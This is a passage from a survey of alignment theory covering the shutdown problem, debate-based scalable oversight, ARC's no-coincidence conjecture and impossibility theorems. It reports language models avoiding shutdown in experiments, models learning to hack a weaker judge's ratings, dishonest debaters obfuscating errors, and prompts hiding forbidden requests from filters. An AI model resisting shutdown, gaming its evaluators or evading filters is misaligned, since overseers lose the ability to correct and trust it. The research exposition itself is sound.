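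Most of these conditions are hard to give up. An agent that never thought ahead or never waited for a larger gain would be of little use. Designers could train an agent to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts they could confirm that the dislike was strong and general enough. It is also unclear what counts as interference, since an agent could delay its shutdown by manipulating its user, which is resistance, or by doing good work, which is not.

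### Dropping completeness

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up completeness. The agent would have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however much better one became. He calls this POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", and defines lacking a preference as choosing at random.

Incomplete preferences are common. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they considered pistachio exactly as good as plain mint, they would prefer mint with chips to pistachio.

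The standard objection is that such people can be exploited. They might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. An agent that noticed this danger might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports this reply with theorems, against John Wentworth and David Lorell's argument that incomplete preferences lead agents to choose strictly worse strategies.

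Another worry is that an agent that sticks to its plans might choose at random between a short life and a long one, land on the long one, and then defend it. Thornley answers that a competent agent will never face such a choice, because it will never be certain when it will be shut down. Each of its actions leaves some chance of every possible lifespan and changes only the probabilities. He argues that an agent with no preference between two outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as someone who likes all ice cream flavours equally will not bribe the seller to rig a prize wheel that picks the flavour.

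His example is an agent that wants only paperclips:

| | If shut down after one step | If shut down after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. An agent that satisfies POST and won't give anything up for such shifts compares the options separately at each length. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at either length, so the agent allows it, even though nobody would want it to have that goal.

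The proof requires that, for every way to resist shutdown, there is a way to allow it that is at least as good for each possible length and better for at least one. This condition usually holds when resisting takes time or money. But if an agent could copy itself to a larger computer that also let it make more paperclips per step, resisting would be better at some lengths, and the theorem would not determine what the agent does. Thornley therefore presents the proposal as a third line of defence, behind training agents to do what people want and training them not to resist shutdown.

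*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from a different model. In this model, a person sends a machine their preferences and a shutdown instruction, and the machine can block or cause its own shutdown by changing the instruction. The paper argues for incomplete preferences and for utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.

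### Experiments and the price of neutrality

Researchers have begun to test whether training can produce such agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button makes the game last longer. The agents earn less if they keep choosing games of the same length. The researchers measured neutrality by

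−Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the game has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores 0.47. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

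So agents can be trained to behave this way, at least on a small grid. But these agents choose directly between lengths, while the argument for safety is about capable agents that choose between probabilities.

Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a large loss. Suppose the short game contains one coin and the long game 100. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and collects 100 coins. A neutral agent chooses it half the time and averages 50.5, but still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because it collects every coin available in whichever game it plays. The loss grows without limit as coins are added to the long game. Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

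The drawback would also appear outside games. If running out of power counts as shutdown, a neutral delivery robot would not spend five minutes recharging to avoid stopping halfway through its round. Its designers could count only pressing the button as shutdown, or order the robot to recharge, but they would have to anticipate each such case.

Thorstad also doubts that the theorems show that the problem is hard in the cases that matter most. They describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. A shutdown request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about the outcome may change its mind. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also distinguish between interfering with the button after a request and interfering without one, which violates a condition of the first theorem. The conclusion then holds only if we assume that the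 agent badly misunderstands what people want or hardly cares about it.

That assumption is less far-fetched than it sounds, since people want an off switch in case training has gone wrong. Even an agent that cares about people's wishes may not defer to them. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies an AI assistant and a person who share the same goals but each know things the other does not. Giving either of them more information can make the assistant wait for the person's decision more or less often.

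Tests on language models have given mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. According to Thorstad, researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. This suggests that the models were trying to finish an assigned task under unclear instructions, not protecting themselves. But the theorems describe an agent that is competent at its task and willing to remove obstacles to it, and clear instructions help only if the agent gives them priority over the task.

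## Debate between AI systems: where complexity barriers enter alignment research

People can correct an AI system, or decide when to turn it off, only if they can tell whether it is doing what they want. This is difficult when its work is too long or too complex for them to check, a problem researchers call *scalable oversight*. In one proposed solution, *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge.

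Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate. Both systems see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most useful true things. Each system is trained to win, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method relies on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question.

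### A debate about prime numbers

Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 32. The answer is 11, but Alice says 12. The judge can add and can check whether one number is prime, but doesn't have time to check them all. So Alice must split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

1. Alice says there are 6 primes from 0 to 15 and 6 from 16 to 31. Bob picks the second half, which really has 5.
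2. Alice says there are 3 from 16 to 23 and 3 from 24 to 31. Bob picks the second half, which has 2.
3. Alice says there is 1 from 24 to 27 and there are 2 from 28 to 31. Bob picks the first half, which has none.
4. Alice says that neither 24 nor 25 is prime, but that one of 26 and 27 is. Bob picks 26 and 27.
5. Alice says that 27 is the prime. Bob disagrees.

The judge works out that 27 = 3 × 9, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the error elsewhere, but if a total is wrong, at least one of the two halves must be wrong too. If she had said 11 and kept telling the truth, Bob would have had no false claim to challenge. For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take 100 rounds and the judge would still check only one number.

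The same idea works for every problem in PSPACE, since all of them reduce to deciding whether a formula with quantifiers is true. Alice chooses a value for each "there exists" variable and tries to make the formula true, while Bob chooses a value for each "for every" variable and tries to make it false. The judge only has to evaluate the formula on the chosen values. Alice can always win if the formula is true, and Bob can if it is false.

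With optimal play, a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE if the debate is long enough. If only one debater speaks, and only once, the judge can decide the problems in NP. Allowing the other debater one reply extends this to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Irving and colleagues describe this theorem as an analogy, because real systems do not play perfectly. They also ran a small experiment in which two programs debated which digit an image showed. The programs chose which pixels to reveal to a classifier but could not alter them. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

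### Human judgement as an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as an oracle. In a query, a person might judge whether a contract clause is fair and answer yes or no. The debaters predict what the person would say, so only the judge's queries take up human time.

Treating human judgement as a black box, or oracle, limits which theorems about interactive proofs can help. According to Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, once computations can use an oracle, results such as IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem "are actually false", in the sense that they fail for some oracles. The proof that IP = PSPACE relies on arithmetization, and nobody knows how to turn a person's judgement into a low-degree polynomial. The proof of the debate theorem doesn't need polynomials, because the judge evaluates the formula only on zeros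 and ones and can query the oracle directly.

Relativization has the opposite role here from its role in P versus NP, because a protocol that relies on arbitrary human judgement has to relativize. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as saying that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety.

The 2018 theorem has another weakness, which is that the honest debater may need exponential time. *Doubly-efficient debate* removes this requirement. Suppose an oracle machine can solve a problem in T steps, with queries of length at most l. Then there is a debate protocol in which

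- the honest debater takes O(T log T) steps,
- the judge takes O(l log T) steps, and
- the judge asks for a constant number of human judgements, however large T is.

The honest debater wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. Alice writes out the whole computation, including her predictions of the human judgements, and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. To train a system to write contracts, for example, a person would read a few sentences of each contract instead of the whole document.

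People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so a second theorem lets the oracle answer at random. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and leaves out a study because she thinks it is flawed. She states a probability of 3/4 that a human rater would agree. If Bob challenges her estimate, the judge asks multiple raters and compares the result with it.

Errors too small to detect at any one step could still add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes that changing every answer's probability by at most x changes the probability of the final result by at most Kx. The judge then needs O(K²) human judgements, regardless of the computation's length. The constant is large, so the published protocol would take about 20 million judgements for K = 1.

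*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to read. If a circuit with s gates computes the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob disputes, its output and its two inputs. For a million gates, that is 23 bits.

This makes it hard to prove that a judge must read much more. If some problem in NP required the judge to read log₂ n + 6 bits for inputs of length n, every circuit for it would need at least 8n gates. When the paper appeared in February, the best known lower bound was about 5n. The superlinear bound from the autumn is higher, but a lower bound on the bits a judge must read still implies one on circuit size. For instance, showing that a judge must read 1.5 log₂ n bits would give a circuit lower bound of n^1.5/8.

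### What the second debater adds

Suppose the answer to a question depends on whether an odd number of people out of a million would say yes. One wrong prediction reverses the answer. If the judge can question only one AI system, it has to check almost every prediction. With two debaters, one lists all the predictions and the other points to a wrong one, so the judge needs only a single query to check it.

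Chen, Kalai and Xi cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that efficient interactive proofs with one prover cannot work for every computation with an oracle. They would still prefer to avoid debate, because it needs two equally able systems, at least one of which tells the truth. They found two situations in which one system is enough.

In the first case, the computation is *robust*, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If the AI system is limited to polynomial time, the judge can then check a random sample whose size is on the order of 1/ε, or 100 answers for ε = 1%. In the second case, the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial, which is the kind of access that the definition of algebrization allows, and one query is enough.

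The claim that useful results must relativize is therefore too strong. It holds if we know nothing about human judgement, but a designer may be able to make a task robust by asking several people the same question. It is much less clear that human judgement resembles a low-degree polynomial.

### Obfuscated arguments

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out every step of an argument that people can follow. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that lead it quickly to the right answer, even though the full argument would be far too long to write down. The debate about primes avoids this problem by expanding only one part of the argument at a time, but it works only if Bob can tell which part is wrong.

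In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is believed to be extremely hard. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he could reliably pick out a false one only if he could factor the number. He has to guess a range, Alice divides it into ten more, and they repeat this until one number is left. The judge checks that number, which is almost certainly not a factor, and Alice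 wins.

The judge cannot solve the problem by distrusting every long argument, because honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Two of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano studied already had about 30 steps when less than half of the argument had been expanded. Even if each of 30 steps is independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 74%. A dishonest opponent can say that an honest argument probably contains a mistake without saying where, and an honest debater has to say the same thing about an obfuscated argument.

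Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, where the prover sends a single message. This would be much less than PSPACE. They based this conclusion on examples and on the lack of any known way to tell the two kinds of argument apart. They did not prove that every debate protocol must have the problem.

### Prover-estimator debate

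In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the *prover*, still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the *estimator*, now gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. Alice then picks one and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and a human judges the last one.

In the RSA example, Bob can give each of Alice's ten statements a 90% chance of being true. To win, Alice has to find a probability that is wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. If she says the first probability is too low, she gains 0.1 if the statement is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is zero, so she can no longer benefit from an error that neither of them can find.

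In general, Bob can find probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth by playing repeatedly against her strategy and adjusting his estimates. The new difficulty is for an honest Alice, because Bob could defeat a correct argument by being slightly doubtful about many of its parts. The theorem therefore assumes that

- Alice can correctly answer every smaller question that she raises, and
- her argument is *stable*, meaning that if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ.

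Suppose Alice argues that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. To change the conclusion, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If an argument instead has q parts and fails when any one of them is wrong, ρ is q.

Under these assumptions, Alice answers almost every question correctly if training reaches an equilibrium of the game. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol may reject it, but Bob can still defeat false claims. The first version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error.

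The proven bounds on computation are still too high for practical use. An argument that divides each claim into q parts over d rounds has about q^d steps if Alice writes it all out. Ignoring smaller factors, the bound on Bob's work is about 2^(3q) · ρ^(2d). When ρ = q, this is more than the work of writing out the argument. When ρ = 4, the method can save work only if q is more than 16, and then 2^(3q) is over 10¹⁵. These figures are upper bounds, so trained systems might do much better, but the theorem does not show that they will.

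### Experiments with debate

The theorems assume that the judge follows the rules and that human judgement is reliable. Experiments show what happens when the judge makes systematic mistakes that a debater can learn to exploit.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to get higher ratings as its answers became less accurate. Adding a critic trained to argue that the solutions were wrong largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

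The improvement depended on limiting the length of the criticism. In early experiments without a limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead systems to exploit the judge unless designers restrict the debaters. A limit of up to 150 words worked, but it could prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

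*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it.

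Letting the models reply to each other made no measurable difference, and a single criticism gave most of the benefit. An answer followed by one criticism corresponds to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, whereas deciding PSPACE problems takes a long exchange. These experiments therefore support using a critic but give little evidence for the most powerful part of the theory, which depends on long exchanges.

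Results with human judges are encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. It started below 50% partly because about half the participants were selected to start with a false belief about the topic. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not help, but combining several people's judgements after a debate in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%.

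Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

People can also be manipulated. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used unnecessary jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only manipulations that had already changed at least one AI judge's verdict. Arbitrary manipulations would probably have less effect, but a debater trained to win would also keep the ones that work.

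### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Complexity theory can also measure how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) models N agents that exchange messages about M objectives. Each objective scores every possible state of a task from 0 to 1, and a task has at most D states. Two agents agree on an objective if their expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

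Aaronson had shown that two agents who start with the same prior probabilities need only about 1/(δε²) messages to agree on one objective, however many states there are. With ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 1,000. Nayebi drops the assumption of a shared prior, because an AI system is unlikely to start with the same beliefs as each person it works with. He gives a protocol that needs at most about

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

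messages. For one objective and two agents, this is about D + 10,000 with the same values of ε and δ. If it takes 100 bits to describe a state, D can be as large as 2¹⁰⁰, so the protocol is hopelessly slow.

An upper bound like this does not rule out a faster protocol. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which shows that agreement is infeasible with exponentially many objectives or agents, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. He calls this a "fundamental computational barrier", but it limits how quickly agents can agree rather than what a proof technique can establish, so it is not a barrier result in the complexity theorist's sense.

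How much this matters depends on whether an AI system has to reach a separate agreement on every objective. Someone who tells an assistant not to delete their photographs has also given it evidence about how to treat their letters. A system that generalizes well from one to the other may need far fewer messages than the worst-case bounds imply. Nayebi treats the bounds as a guide to what designers should avoid, and looks for conditions that keep the number of states manageable.

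### A reason for every coincidence

Debate uses AI systems as black boxes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a program can behave badly on certain inputs that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs would find. This is one reason to examine a system's internals as well.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to explain why trained neural networks behave as they do. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

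The conjecture concerns *reversible* circuits, whose gates never lose information, with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence, P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output ending in ten zeros. The chance that none did would be about e^(−1024), or less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴.

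Some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. If a circuit reverses every bit, for example, an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones. The conjecture says that there is a polynomial-time verifier that reads a circuit and a piece of advice, such that

- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept, and
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice does.

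The advice is meant to explain the coincidence and does not have to be a proof. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no apparent pattern has about a 1/e (37%) chance of having property P, so leaving those bits unchanged makes the coincidence unsurprising. A verifier may have to accept all circuits of this kind, including those without the property.

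The 99% figure is essential, because if the verifier had to reject every circuit without property P, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Given any Boolean formula, we can build a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits alone if the first n satisfy the formula and reverses them otherwise. This circuit has property P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so such a verifier would give short certificates of unsatisfiability. The conjecture requires much less, because the verifier can make mistakes on circuits with unusual structure.

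ARC hopes to apply the same idea to neural networks. A trained network performs far better than a random one, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if nothing in its structure explained it. ARC wants to give the explanation to other programs, so it would not have to make sense to people. The programs could use it to detect when a network is producing its output in an unusual way or to estimate the chance of a rare failure.

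The conjecture is still far from this. Even if it is true, it guarantees only that a verifier and suitable advice exist, without showing how to find them. It also concerns random reversible circuits, which have little in common with trained networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose random wide neural networks as a closer comparison. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with an additional assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

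The Alignment Research Center has said it might change direction if the conjecture turned out to be false. Its more recent work has a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes as learning more about a network's outputs from its structure than running it on random inputs would reveal.

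## Do alignment's impossibility theorems work like barriers?

In 2023 Chris Olah of Anthropic posted a diagram of how hard it might be to make AI safe, with a scale labeled "trivial", "steam engine", "Apollo", "P vs. NP" and "impossible". The theorems about checking, teaching and shutting down AI systems might be a reason to place alignment near the hard end, if they do for alignment what barriers do for P versus NP.

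### What "P vs. NP" means on the scale

The scale follows Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which treats the difficulty of building safe advanced AI as unknown. In the easiest scenarios, existing training methods are largely enough. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but a large research effort can prevent it. In the worst, safety is essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic's role would be to gather evidence of this and warn the world. Anthropic treats this last possibility as something people might learn from experience and cites no theorem for it.

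*How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), a post on the Alignment Forum, puts numbers on the labels, using rough estimates from language models:

| | Person-years of work |
|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Apollo and the rocketry behind it | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety so far | 3,600–27,000 |

P versus NP therefore comes after Apollo on the scale even though far fewer people have worked on it. Unlike with Apollo, hiring more people might not help. The post suggests that anyone who puts alignment there should believe that most current work will be useless for superintelligent systems, and that success depends on some abstract advance that almost nobody is pursuing. Its author doubts both, because safety in most fields comes from adding one precaution after another.

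Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, thinks alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo program but is "somewhat skeptical" that it is as hard as P versus NP. His worries in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) do not depend on theorems either. He argues that people may be unable to check the work of systems smarter than themselves, and that training on long real-world tasks may reward systems for acquiring power.

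### Arguing from theorems to difficulty

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues from theorems. He illustrates four kinds of control with a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car stops as soon as the passenger says "Please stop the car!", even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without being asked, because the passenger would benefit from exercise. Yampolskiy argues that none of these guarantees both safety and control.

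His argument against explicit control is a paradox. If someone orders a system to "Disobey!", it violates the order whatever it does. This shows that no system can carry out every order, but people cannot obey that order either. A car that ignored contradictory orders could still obey an order to stop.

Yampolskiy then surveys impossibility results from control theory and other fields, and concludes that solving the control problem "would imply that multiple established results are wrong". This follows only if a solution would have to do what those results rule out. Turing's theorem, for instance, does not conflict with the verification of the seL4 kernel.

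Yampolskiy also concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for that case would cover the easier ones. But an impossibility proof for the hardest case would not rule out solutions for easier ones. He himself notes that people can fully check a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility", including the claims that verifying safety is coNP-complete and that safe systems make up a vanishing fraction of possible systems. It adds that society will tolerate fewer errors as AI becomes more powerful, so safety standards will rise while verifying safety becomes harder.

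Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is more cautious. He accepts that the theorems describe worst cases and that narrow alignment problems have solutions, but argues that worst cases are the right ones to study when people ask for general guarantees.

None of these papers sets out the comparison with complexity theory in full. It has four steps:

1. The barriers are evidence that P versus NP is deeply difficult.
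2. They are evidence because they rule out most of the methods people had for solving it.
3. The theorems about alignment rule out most of the methods people have for aligning AI systems.
4. The theorems are therefore evidence that alignment is deeply difficult.

The record of past barriers gives the first step only modest support. The third can be checked one theorem at a time.

### Theorists who use limits as a guide

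Some theorists respond to limits by looking for a better question. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment*, an October 2025 talk that he wrote up that December, starts from the worry that alignment has progressed almost entirely through experiments, and that the resulting methods might fail against a superintelligence. He has no systematic theory, but he lists problems that complexity theorists could work on.

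Deciding whether any input makes a neural network output 1 is NP-hard, so researchers should not expect an efficient method that works for every network. Aaronson asks instead what they can learn in polynomial time from a network's weights that they could not learn by running it. He doubts the Alignment Research Center's conjecture that unlikely coincidences in networks have short explanations, and suspects the reasons are usually inscrutable. But he likes the question because either answer would be informative.

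Another problem, from Eric Neyman at the same organization, is whether a record of training helps people understand the finished model, and whether a digest about as short as the model would help as much. Aaronson suggests a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. The training data is a huge number x, and the model is bˣ modulo N, where N is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows x can easily compute cˣ modulo N for other numbers c. A short digest of x would also be enough, but computing it seems to require factoring N.

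Nayebi also looks for ways around the limits he proves. In his slides for the same workshop, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment* (2025), he proposes to find "complexity barriers in best-case settings" and then develop strategies that avoid them.

### Five questions

To see how closely the theorems about alignment resemble barriers, we can ask five questions about each result:

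- **Exact target:** is the goal that the result is supposed to obstruct stated exactly?
- **Methods in use:** does it cover the techniques people rely on?
- **Free choice:** does it still apply if a designer can choose which system to build? (For a barrier, the counterpart is a mathematician choosing any proof in the family.)
- **High probability:** does it survive if "always" becomes "with high probability"?
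- **Guidance:** can we learn from it what a successful approach must contain?

| | Exact target | Methods in use | Free choice | High probability | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relativization | Yes | Yes, in 1975 | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |
| Natural proofs | Yes | Yes, in 1994 | Yes, given strong cryptography | Not applicable | Yes |
| Algebrization | Yes | Yes, in 2008 | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |
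| Rice's theorem | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Löb's theorem | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Preferences from behaviour | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority cycles | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Unhackable proxies | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Shutdown theorems | Partly | Unclear | No | Partly | Yes |
| Limits on prompt filters | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
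| Cost of agreement | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |

### Is the target exact?

P ≠ NP is a precise statement, and everyone agrees on what would count as a proof, but alignment has no agreed, precise definition. Aaronson observes that theorems like IP = PSPACE apply only to claims stated mathematically, and suggests that translating "this AI will be nice" into such a claim may be "90% of the problem".

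Großmann adds that what counts as aligned can change, because people's values change and AI systems may help to change them. If harmful results count as misalignment after the fact, nobody can test the claim that a system is aligned. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer in 2000. People at the time might have called this aligned, but if transformers later caused great harm, anyone judging by results would call it misaligned.

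Most of the theorems therefore work only partly like barriers. Each concerns a precisely defined property, but people can reasonably disagree about whether an aligned system needs it. An unhackable proxy, for example, would be desirable, but a system could behave well without one.

Rice's theorem works like a barrier because it applies to any definition of alignment that concerns a program's behaviour and that only some programs meet.

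### Does it cover real methods and real designers?

When Baker, Gill and Solovay published their oracles, almost every known technique for comparing complexity classes relativized. By contrast, no AI developer relies on an algorithm that checks every possible program, or on an agent that acts only when it finds a proof. Impossibility theorems about these methods therefore rule out little that developers planned to do.

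Results about reward models and proxy rewards are closer to practice, because developers train language models with both. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) also starts from deployed systems. It studies training that makes harmful outputs rarer without making any of them impossible, combined with filters that have limited computing power.

Großmann cites a related theorem by Sarah Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This could happen if a model can decode messages that the filter cannot, because an attacker could then hide a forbidden request inside a harmless-looking prompt. The table has "partly" under free choice because a designer could build a different model, though a model unable to decode such messages might be less useful.

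Designers can often avoid a theorem about AI systems by building a system that halts, limiting what it can access, or trying to train an agent with incomplete preferences. But they cannot choose the people the system serves, which is why the theorems about inferring preferences from behaviour and about majority cycles both get a "yes" here. The first gets only a "partly" for methods in use, because practical methods already assume that people roughly pursue what they want.

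Another difference is that Nayebi's lower bound may be stronger than a barrier. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, he describes it as a limit on alignment "itself, not merely to particular methods". Even if he is right, it applies only to alignment in his sense, which is agreement on a given list of objectives, and a designer may be able to shorten that list.

### What happens when "always" becomes "almost always"?

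Several of the impossibility theorems about alignment assume that no risk of failure is acceptable, but engineers accept small risks all the time. Asking whether a small risk is acceptable makes little sense for barriers in complexity theory, because mathematicians do not accept a proof that is 99% valid.

Suppose we want to know whether a system fails on more than one in 1,000 typical inputs. If it did, its chance of passing 4,605 random tests would be at most

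(1 − 0.001)^4,605 ≈ 1%.

So if it passes them all, we can be fairly confident that its failure rate is lower, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out. Lower rates require more tests. Yao puts the required error rate at one in a billion, which would take about 4.6 billion tests to check.

Yao argues that allowing a small error ε does not help, because his results carry over from ε = 0 to ε > 0. But he uses ε in two ways. Sometimes it is the fraction of inputs on which a system is unsafe. In his definition of "ε-robust safety", it is a distance, and the system must avoid catastrophe on every input and on all inputs within that distance of it. This is at least as strict as requiring that the system never cause a catastrophe, so a hardness result for this definition does not show that approximate safety is hard to check.

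Großmann's better reply is that a system that fails once in a million uses will fail 1,000 times a day if it is used a billion times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a failure does. Random testing also reveals little about inputs that an attacker chooses, or about situations that first arise after the tests.

Some theorems still hold in full after the change. For instance, we cannot tell from Ann's behaviour alone whether she likes tea, however often she chooses it. Nayebi's bound already allows approximate agreement with high probability.

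Majority cycles are a mixed case. They rule out a ranking that agrees with every majority. But in the smallest cycle, where majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the ranking A, B, C still agrees with two of the three. More generally, any ranking or its reverse agrees with at least half of the majorities.

### What can a designer learn from it?

The barriers are useful because they show what a proof needs, such as a step that does not relativize or a property that few functions have.

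Some alignment theorems are equally specific. Inferring goals from behaviour requires an assumption about how people plan, or evidence besides behaviour. An agent that trusts its successor needs grounds for trust other than a proof in its own formal system. Thornley's theorems led him to a particular design. Ball and colleagues' result suggests that a model has to recognize harmful requests itself rather than rely only on a weaker filter around it.

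Rice's theorem is less informative, because it forces a compromise on anyone building a checker but gives no hint about which one to choose.

### Do many impossibilities add up?

Yao calls his five pillars independent, and Yampolskiy's argument is also stronger because he surveys many fields. If unrelated theorems all obstruct alignment, it would be a strange coincidence for the problem to be easy.

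These theorems should count as one piece of evidence because they are less independent than they look. Rice's theorem, the containment theorem and Gödel's and Löb's theorems all use diagonalization or self-reference. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends Gödel's theorem to derive further limits on security and alignment. Gumbau Mezquita says that in his own results, the same obstruction applies to checking a fixed system and checking one that modifies itself. He finds it again when one AI system supervises another, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would be just as hard to verify as that system.

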